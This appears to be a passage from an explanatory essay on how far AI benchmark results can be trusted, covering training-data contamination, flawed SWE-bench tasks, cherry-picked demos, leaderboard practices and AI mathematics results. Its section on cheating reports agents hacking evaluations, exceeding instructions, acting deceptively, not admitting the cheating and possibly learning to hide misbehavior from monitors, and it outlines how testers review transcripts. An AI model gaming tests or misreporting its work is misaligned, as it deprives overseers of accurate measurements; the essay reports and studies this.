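A test covers tasks that somebody selected, but users bring their own letters, spreadsheets and broken programs, which are too varied for any developer to have prepared for. If models were good only at benchmarks, programmers in particular would have noticed by now. Ordinary users also lack the expert setup that testers spend weeks on, so their experience shows how a model performs for people without special skills.

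Wide use doesn't show how often a technology makes mistakes, because users don't report the mistakes they never notice, and a billion users can miss the same kind of mistake as easily as one. It also doesn't show whether something else would have done better. To learn either, somebody has to compare the outputs with the right answers, including in cases where nobody complained.

Wide use does make it easier to test whether a technology works, because it leaves records. The Michigan researchers could test the sepsis model without building a laboratory because their hospital had stored the model's scores and what later happened to each patient. Those records contained evidence of the model's weakness before anyone analyzed them.

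## Are high scores produced by leaked answers or by cheating?

Epic's sepsis model looked accurate partly because it had picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A language model can also score well for the wrong reasons. Its training data may have included the test's questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, or it may exploit a weakness in the test instead of doing the task, which they call reward hacking. In both cases, other people could reproduce the score and still misinterpret it, as they did with the drop in LK-99's resistance.

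### How answers reach a model

Developers train models on trillions of words, many of them from the public internet, where many benchmarks are published. The simplest leak is an exact copy of a question and its answer. Developers try to remove such copies by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test, but this search misses a question that somebody has reworded or translated into another programming language.

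Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They converted benchmark questions and training passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, looked for close matches, and had another model judge whether the matches were equivalent. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the general text that came first. Even so, they found equivalents for 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest questions, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. They also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported scores. They found no equivalents for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries.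 Olmo is probably not unusually contaminated, but few other developers publish the data that outsiders would need to check their models.

A model can also learn an answer from text about it. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs in public software, and the release notes for a later version often describe the fix.

Finally, a model with web access can look the answer up during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test, with answers, on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site. In one case an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions across the three benchmarks they tested fell by roughly 15 points.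 Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, but they could have found answers elsewhere.

### Looking for leaks from the outside

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in a model's behavior. The most direct test is to ask the model to recite the benchmark. If it reproduces a solution word for word, including arbitrary details such as a programmer's comments, that solution was almost certainly in its training data. A failure to recite is only weak evidence that the solution wasn't there, because a model can remember the useful part of an answer without being able to quote it.

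Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a method that doesn't require recitation. It works on models that reveal the probability they assign to each word:

1. The tester measures how confidently the model predicts the text of one test item.
2. The tester puts another item from the same test in front of it and measures again.
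3. The tester repeats this for every item. The contamination score is the percentage of items on which confidence fell.

With an unfamiliar test, the extra item usually raises the model's confidence, because the model learns something about the style of the questions. With a memorized test, the extra item adds little new information and tends to disturb the model's recall. Zawalski and colleagues tested this method on models with known training data. In 99.9% of comparisons, a dataset that a model had seen scored higher than one it had not, compared with 89.6% for the best older method they tried. A high score does not prove that a model saw the test, because training on closely related material also raises the score, and some unseen datasets scored as high as 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning.

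Testers can also change a question's numbers or wording to check whether a model can still solve it. A model that has memorized the original answer will tend to repeat it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented leak in a major benchmark concerns SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled this version in 2024, after experts had screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier one.

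By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- 49 tasks had tests that demanded details the instructions didn't mention. In one, the code had to contain a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
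- 26 tasks had tests for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.
- 7 tasks had other problems.

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the auditors did not check 362 of the remaining tasks for flaws. If nobody could pass the flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%.

Some models had information about the tasks that was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, which involved the software Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django and guessed that the hidden tests would check the new behavior.

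OpenAI then tested three models for leaked answers: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received the full details of each task and questioned the tested model for up to 15 rounds to find out what it had memorized. All three models could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix with the correct line numbers from only the task's identification code. GPT-5's questions might have revealed the answers it had been given, so OpenAI had another model check for this and then reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

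The audit is credible because OpenAI was criticizing a benchmark it had helped to create, and it found the first signs of contamination in its own model. But OpenAI published examples, not a count of how many tasks each model could recite, so the audit shows that answers had leaked but not how much of any score the leaks explain. The 31 suspicious successes, which account for 6.2 percentage points, give a rough idea, though some of them may have been good guesses.

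Flawed tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so the two errors partly cancel. A model that scores 80.9% has passed about 404 tasks, but nobody can tell from the score whether it solved nearly all of the 418 tasks in which the auditors found no serious flaw, or solved fewer of those and passed some flawed ones from memory. OpenAI was right to stop reporting this benchmark, because differences of a few points near the top no longer meant much. Leaks worth about six points would still leave most of an 80% score intact, so they don't show that the models couldn't fix bugs.

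### The replacement was also flawed

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The same search for leaks had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks), and teams of five engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, which make a good solution more likely to fail. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main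 problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%, which means about 587 tasks passed. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests could account for about 30 of those. That leaves at least 26 tasks, or about 36 by the engineers' count, in which the model met requirements that the instructions omitted or misstated. The model may have inferred the requirements from the surrounding code, which is a real programming skill, or it may have remembered them. Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

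Both audits came after the benchmarks were already widely used, and the first benchmark had already been carefully screened. New benchmarks probably contain similar faults that nobody has looked for yet. AI agents can now do much of the checking, which makes such audits cheaper.

### How much a leak can add

Suppose 20% of a test's questions have leaked, and a model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67%. If it would otherwise have got 60% on the leaked questions too, the leak added 7 points. In general:

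inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy on them with the leak − accuracy on them without it)

For Perplexity's agents on Humanity's Last Exam, the effect on the overall score was about half a point (about 15 points on 3.4% of questions). On ZebraLogic, Olmo's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in the training stage whose data contained copies of half the test's puzzles. Even if the copies explain the whole rise, they added only 4.5 points. Larger effects are possible. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Meta's Llama 3 report that overlap with the training data might have added up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. Effects of this size could easily change which of two closely matched models ranks first.

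Leaked answers could not have produced the rise on FrontierMath's hardest problems, where the best score went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. If the models' real ability had stayed at 5% and they had answered every leaked problem correctly, the leaked share p would have to satisfy 100p + 5 × (1 − p) = 97.6. This gives p = 92.6 / 95, so about 97% of the problems would have had to leak. That can happen to a public benchmark, which anyone can copy in full, but Epoch AI never published these problems and kept some of FrontierMath even from OpenAI.

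### What happens when a whole test leaks

A complete leak of a test can give an incapable model a high score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on ordinary text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as badly as models that had never seen the test, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

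The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Scores fell back to almost zero, regardless of the model's size or how many copies it had seen. The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics from them, though a larger model might also have learned some of the methods. Adding randomness to the choice of each word also exposed the heavily contaminated models. It cut some of their scores by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated models. One wrong word can prevent a model from reproducing a memorized solution, while a model that understands the problem has other ways to reach the answer.

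The largest of these small models was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test come to 140 million, or 2% of the total. Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the same share would take more than 200,000 copies. Bigger models memorize more easily and would need a smaller share, but it is still hard to see how enough copies could get in by accident.

Bordt and colleagues studied smaller doses in models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data, repeated some more often than others, and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their smallest and largest models:

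| Times the question appeared in training | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.2 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 67.6 |
| 12 | 56.9 | 82.3 |
| 144 | 96.5 | 95.4 |

When leaked questions appeared four times in the training text, the larger model gained 15 points, but the smaller one gained only 6. The researchers had trained these models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the most efficient use of computing power according to a well-known rule. Developers now usually train on far more text, more than ten times as much for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version, and the extra text makes models forget. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on 15 times the recommended amount, questions that had appeared 12 times no longer gave it a measurable advantage. In another run, they put all the leaked questions early in the training. After five times the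 recommended amount of clean text, even 144 repetitions had no measurable effect.

They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model partway through its training. Training it on questions four times raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the basic experiment and also observed forgetting, but 144 repetitions still had a statistically significant effect at the end of training.

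*The Contamination Paradox*, a short paper from 2025, explains why leaks can matter a great deal in one experiment and hardly at all in another. A model memorizes a test if it has enough parameters and if memorizing the test noticeably improves its predictions of the training data as a whole. The size of that improvement depends on the test's share of the training data, which is much larger when a few copies appear in a small training set than when the same copies appear among trillions of words.

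This is less reassuring because the leading models have been able to recite parts of SWE-bench Verified. They have far more capacity than any model in these experiments. Kimi K3, for example, has 1,750 times as many parameters as the largest model that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch. Popular software is also copied and discussed many times throughout the training data, and Bordt and colleagues found that models remember best what they see repeatedly throughout training. A model may therefore remember a famous bug fix in Django well enough to raise its score, though an obscure quiz that appeared once is probably harmless.

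### When a model learns the type of question

A less obvious problem is that training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score without improving the broader skill being tested. Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo extra training on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the mysteries it had seen, and it rose to 87.3% on the half it had not seen, so memory of the answers can't explain the gain. Training on reworded versions of the mysteries raised accuracy just as much. But accuracy stayed at about 28% on True Detective, a different set of detective puzzles.

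Spiesberger and colleagues also put 500 reworded mysteries among 10,000 training examples, a more realistic amount. Olmo then scored 66.4% on the mysteries whose reworded versions it had seen and 54.4% on the others. A version trained without any of them scored 50.0%. With a second model, Qwen3, the gap between seen and unseen mysteries was similar, but training on reworded mysteries did not help with the unseen ones. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help and sometimes hurt, while training on reworded Python exercises raised Olmo's score on a separate programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like real improvement.

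This is the strongest form of the contamination argument, because the effect remains after copied answers are removed and when the model is tested on unseen questions of the same type. A benchmark score is then evidence that a model can answer that type of question, and weaker evidence of general reasoning. That is enough for many purposes, since someone who needs Python exercises solved doesn't care whether the model can also solve murder mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating their results as a debunking. They say that the gains on benchmarks are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory".

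### Questions that could not have leaked

If leaked answers explained most of what models can do, their scores should collapse on altered or new questions, as they did for the small models trained on copies of MATH. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document published alongside the model, describes a test of this kind. According to *Section 6* of a set of outside notes on the card, Anthropic staff altered questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about reading scientific charts, and tried to keep them equally difficult. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions. Two rival models also did slightly better on the altered versions.

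Anthropic left out results for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not make equally difficult variants and had found a large share of the test's images in the training data. For SWE-bench, it had a model compare each fix with the original human one and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorized the original. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same notes, says the comparison counted copied code and comments but ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Excluding the suspicious tasks hardly changed the scores, however strict the limit. But a model that had memorized only the name of a required parameter, as GPT-5.2 had, might produce a fix that looks original, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The CharXiv result is better evidence because outsiders can repeat that kind of test on any model they can use.

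New examinations are better still, because nobody has to trust the developer's account of its training data. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are released. By the time of the paper, it had covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. The best models did better than the top 1% of human participants overall, so their skill at competition mathematics did not depend on having seen the problems. But none reached 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires full proofs. Epoch AI notes that no model did well at first on the American olympiad earlier that year either. Since models can do badly on new problems, a good result on them is more meaningful.

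By the next IMO, in July 2026, much cheaper models could do far better. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, gave the six problems to eight models, at least five of them open-weight, and announced that a DeepSeek model had reached gold-medal standard for 12 cents. CAISI had tested one of the eight, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April, so that model can't have learned the answers to problems that the organizers first revealed in July.

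For comparison, the American team came second with 207 of a possible 252 points, according to the official IMO results. Two of its six members had perfect scores, and a third ranked ninth in the world with 39 points out of 42.

Cline's test has two weaknesses that could have raised the scores by a few points. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the proofs. They were not told whose proofs they were marking, but they may have been more lenient than human examiners. Cline also fixed faults in its own software after the first round, to give every model its best chance. Neither weakness could have given any model advance access to the problems.

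New olympiad problems resemble earlier ones, and developers train models on thousands of those. Human contestants prepare the same way. A good result on a new olympiad therefore shows that a model can solve unfamiliar problems of a familiar type, but not how well it handles unfamiliar types. Proofs of open problems are stronger evidence on that point, since there was no answer to leak and often no standard method to copy.

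A new test also becomes less reliable once its solutions are online, because they can enter the next model's training data and a model with web access can find them immediately. Testers have to keep writing new questions or keep the old ones secret, and both are expensive.

### Cheating during the test

Keeping test questions secret does not stop a model from getting credit without answering them. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to improve a result as cheating. In its 2026 review of agents at four leading companies, METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive actions or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished.

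Other testers have also caught models cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks without being prompted. The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than raw ability. In the United States, CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations and found several successful cheats on programming and cybersecurity benchmarks. Some models had found published solutions, and others had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

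Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit cheating and described their actions as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

The best source of evidence is the transcript, the record of everything the agent did. Testers use it in roughly this way:

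1. They have another model read each transcript and flag suspicious actions, because there are too many for people to read in full.
2. People check the flagged cases. CAISI did this for every successful cheat it reported.
3. They try the monitoring model on known examples of cheating to estimate how much it misses. AISI did this and still treats its counts as minimums.
4. They don't credit the false successes, and they repair the task or restrict the agent's access before using it again.

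AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

How cheating is scored can change a result enormously, as it did with METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, counts every cheat as a failure. It may be too low, because Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Even so, it is about twice METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so Sol can do long tasks without cheating.

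METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules might prevent some cheating.

However, testers can subtract only the cheating they notice. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a future model appeared to behave much better, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior.

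Tasks that testers know to be impossible would help detect leaked answers and cheating, because any success on one must be false. So far, testers have mostly come across such tasks by accident. AISI once set up a cybersecurity task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert. SWE-bench Verified unintentionally contained dozens of nearly impossible tasks, and GPT-5.2's success on 31 of them was among the first signs that the answers had leaked.

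## How far do selected demonstrations and best results mislead?

A result can mislead even without leaks or cheating if the people who announce it tried many times and published only the best attempt. The success may be real, but readers need to know the number of tries to judge what it means.

### What picking the best does to a result

If a system succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the chance that 50 independent tries all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. With 200 tries, it is about 98%. A company that films every try and releases one that worked is showing a real result, but most viewers will assume that the system usually works.

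Reporting only the best result also inflates scores. Every measured score includes some luck, and the standard error is the typical size of that luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and keeps the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high. For example, suppose each version has a true accuracy of 70% and answers its own random set of 500 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so the best of the 27 will score about 74% on average.

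Thais (2024) writes in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to support exaggerated marketing claims. The rules in 2015 allowed two submissions a week, but Baidu's team used extra accounts to make about 200 in six months.

The effect can easily change which of two similar models ranks first, but it grows slowly with the number of versions tested. The best score among 1,000 equally good versions would be only a little over three standard errors too high. This kind of luck can't explain the rise from about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 40 problems would solve two on average, and even the best of 1,000 runs would typically solve only seven or eight.

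### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, but in the video Gemini seems to watch and comment aloud without delay as a person draws a duck, shuffles cups and plays rock, paper, scissors. The video's description disclosed that the delays had been cut and the answers shortened, but not that the conversation had never happened aloud. According to Google's account of the production, the model had received pictures of all three rock, paper, scissors gestures together, with a hint that they were a game, though in the video it seems to recognize the game from silent gestures alone.

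The model's answers were real, so it could recognize the duck and, with help, the game. The video was not evidence that the model could follow live events and talk about them. OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's voice mode a year later, and Google gave Gemini a similar feature in 2025, so anyone with a phone can now try the scenes that Google staged.

The LK-99 levitation video showed a real effect with the wrong explanation. Google's video correctly attributed its results to a model that recognizes pictures but misrepresented the conditions of the demonstration. Viewers needed access to the material or the model to settle either case. When other people got that access, they found that LK-99 was not a superconductor and that live video assistants worked. Someone who dismissed Google's video in 2023 was right about that demonstration but would have been wrong to conclude that the ability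 was far off.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analyzed two million contests among 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few developers had tested many unreleased versions under anonymous labels and published only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and no academic laboratory had any. According to the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 versions published one, which took second place.

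To measure the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the copies' error ranges overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who keeps the better of two scores benefits from that noise. Arena had a stronger objection to a simulation in the paper, which gives the benefit as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that such numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It added that helping a developer find a version that really is better is part of a benchmark's job.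 When Arena simulated identical versions, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

These numbers are closer than the dispute makes them seem. The error ranges in the experiment with identical copies were about ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% ranges, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 20 points. With more votes, that gain would shrink toward Arena's figure. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes, which can move a model past several rivals but can't make a useless model look capable. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, as they disclosed.

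Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model, not people, judges that test.

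Llama 4's high ranking on Arena also belonged to a different version from the one Meta released for download, which ranked far lower. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes a statement by Arena that Meta should have made clearer that the higher-ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would not have corrected this, because voters really did like the customized version.

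Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, the score of a model tested before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to the new ones, so this largely removes the noise. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. But developers may still test as many versions as Arena has room for, and they receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once. The April rules do neither, so outsiders still can't tell how many versions a developer discarded.

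### Correcting for the winner's luck

Statisticians can estimate how much of a best result is luck if they know the number of tries. Fowler, Smith and colleagues did this in *The Capability Frontier* (2026) for 21 models on 16 benchmarks, running every model ten times on each question. They wanted to know how accurate a system would be if it sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

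The obvious method is to find the model with the most correct answers out of ten on each question, then average those success rates. This gives too high a figure, because the model that did best on a question was often just lucky. For L equally good models with G runs each, the excess is roughly

excess ≈ σ × √(2 ln L / G)

where σ is the typical variation between single runs. More models make the excess larger, and more runs make it smaller. Fowler and colleagues corrected for it in two ways. They measured how the estimate fell as the number of runs grew and extended that curve, and they fitted a statistical model of how hard each question was and what each AI model was good at.

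The correction was usually small. On average, it lowered estimated accuracy from 89.4% to 88.8%, while the best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, it lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. The best single model there scored 35.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was due to luck.

Fowler and colleagues also found that a single run can understate what models can do. If every model tried each question ten times and a perfect judge picked out a correct answer whenever there was one, average accuracy would reach 95.2%, at about 55 times the cost of the best single model. A perfect judge is a large assumption for most questions, because it would have to know the answer already, but it is much more realistic for proofs, which a computer can check. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models,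 so they had a commercial reason to emphasize the gains.

Trends in record scores have the same weakness. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that the highest score at a given level of computing power depends partly on how many models people trained, so the study estimates a high but typical score for each level instead of using the record.

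### How many open problems did AI fail to solve?

The most impressive list of AI successes comes from mathematics in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. AI alone produced many of the solutions, and people with heavy AI assistance produced others.

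Because the list ranks problems by mentions, AI companies could not fill it with easy ones. It also gives a rough count of failures, since 68 of the 100 problems remain open. It doesn't show how many attempts the 32 solutions took, but human mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts either, so comparing this year's solutions with those of earlier decades is reasonably fair.

Announcements of single results are less informative. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. Its wording, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, suggests that this was the total for all ten, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read it as the maximum for each problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems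 it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Published papers support this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that made substantial use of AI, lists 717 records of open problems, of which only 103 (14%) remained open. Attempts at whole lists of problems leave a far larger share open.

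Several groups have now tested AI on whole lists of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two Google DeepMind runs on problems posed by Paul Erdős. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports the first results on the 68 problems that Bloom selected. For its October release, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given its model, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the figures.

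| Run | Problems tried | Solved | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | not given |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | a few hundred dollars per problem |
| Adamczewski, Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | 147 | 30% | up to $50 per problem |
| Adamczewski, Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 44 | 44% | up to $200 per problem |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% | up to $300 per problem |
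| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part | 9% | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

The success rates range from under 1% to 44%, mostly because the problems differ. A DeepMind team used its model Gemini to choose encyclopedia conjectures that were not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. Almost half concern sequences whose entries list no links or references, so few people had probably tried them. Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, wanted the hardest and most interesting problems still open after AI had solved some of the others.

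Even these counts can mislead. In its January run, DeepMind also found old solutions to nine problems that the website had listed as open, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating all 13 as proofs. The nine successes in May were formal statements from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. OpenAI describes 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues say this is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

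Counting failures also raises the price. Adamczewski's average cost for a conjecture that Opus 4.8 resolved was $10. If each of the 345 failures used its full $50, the average rises to about $127 per solution. If OpenAI's failed attempts took as long as its successful ones, each result required about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro instead of three. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that three hours are worth $100 to $1,000, so each result would cost about $1,000 to $11,000, which is still cheap for research mathematics.

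The 3% on Bloom's problems and djbinder's 32 out of 100 are compatible. Astra had one attempt per problem in September, with no human help, and had to write its proof in Lean, which can be much more work than finding the argument. djbinder's count includes unreleased models, larger budgets and human collaborators. With only two successes in 68 problems, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The other four models solved none, but a gap of two problems could be luck.

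### Whether it can be done, and how often

One verified success is enough to show that a system can do something. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the best AI results in mathematics an "existence proof", but Epoch AI wants a fixed set of problems to find out how common such results are. Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem would be just as correct even if Claude had failed at a thousand other problems.

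This holds only if the verification is reliable. The number of false successes to expect is

false successes = number of failed attempts × chance that the check wrongly accepts one

If a check wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, 4,000 failed attempts would produce about 40 false successes, enough for an impressive announcement. With a proof checker such as Lean, the expected number is close to zero if the formal statement correctly expresses the claim being proved. The expected number is higher for papers without Lean code.

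In the Naval Research Laboratory's cold fusion experiments, excess heat appeared less than 6% of the time, close to OpenAI's rate of complete solutions. The laboratory could not rule out that its instruments produced false readings about that often, so its rare successes did not establish that the effect existed. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, so even a rare success is enough to establish that the model produced one.

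Amateurs have learned how easily an apparently new AI solution can turn out to have been published already. Quanta Magazine reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price gave batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. In early January they solved a different problem, number 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. Readers who see only that success can't tell how many problems in the batches went unsolved.

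For most users, how often a system succeeds matters more than whether it ever has. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt, including checking it, divided by the success rate. At a 2% success rate, someone needs 50 attempts on average. That may be worthwhile if a computer can check them, but if a lawyer has to read 50 draft contracts to find the good one, the system isn't worth using, even though a video of that one draft would look impressive.

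### How to prevent selection

The most useful rule is to name the tasks before the run and report the results for all of them. Adamczewski and Bloom did this and published their software, so others can test later models on the same problems under the same conditions. Reports should also state the budget, because the success rate rises with spending. On the encyclopedia conjectures, each tenfold increase in spending raised it by about ten percentage points.

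It also helps if outsiders choose the tasks. For the First Proof project, mathematicians set ten problems they had already solved but not published. OpenAI published its attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026). According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five were likely correct, but one it had been confident about was wrong. If OpenAI had published only the attempts it was most confident in, it might have included the wrong one and left out a correct one.

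For the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty experts review the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. This count takes the best result from the four systems on each problem, so a customer buying only one system would need that system's own score.

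## Why do systems that score well often do worse in real work?

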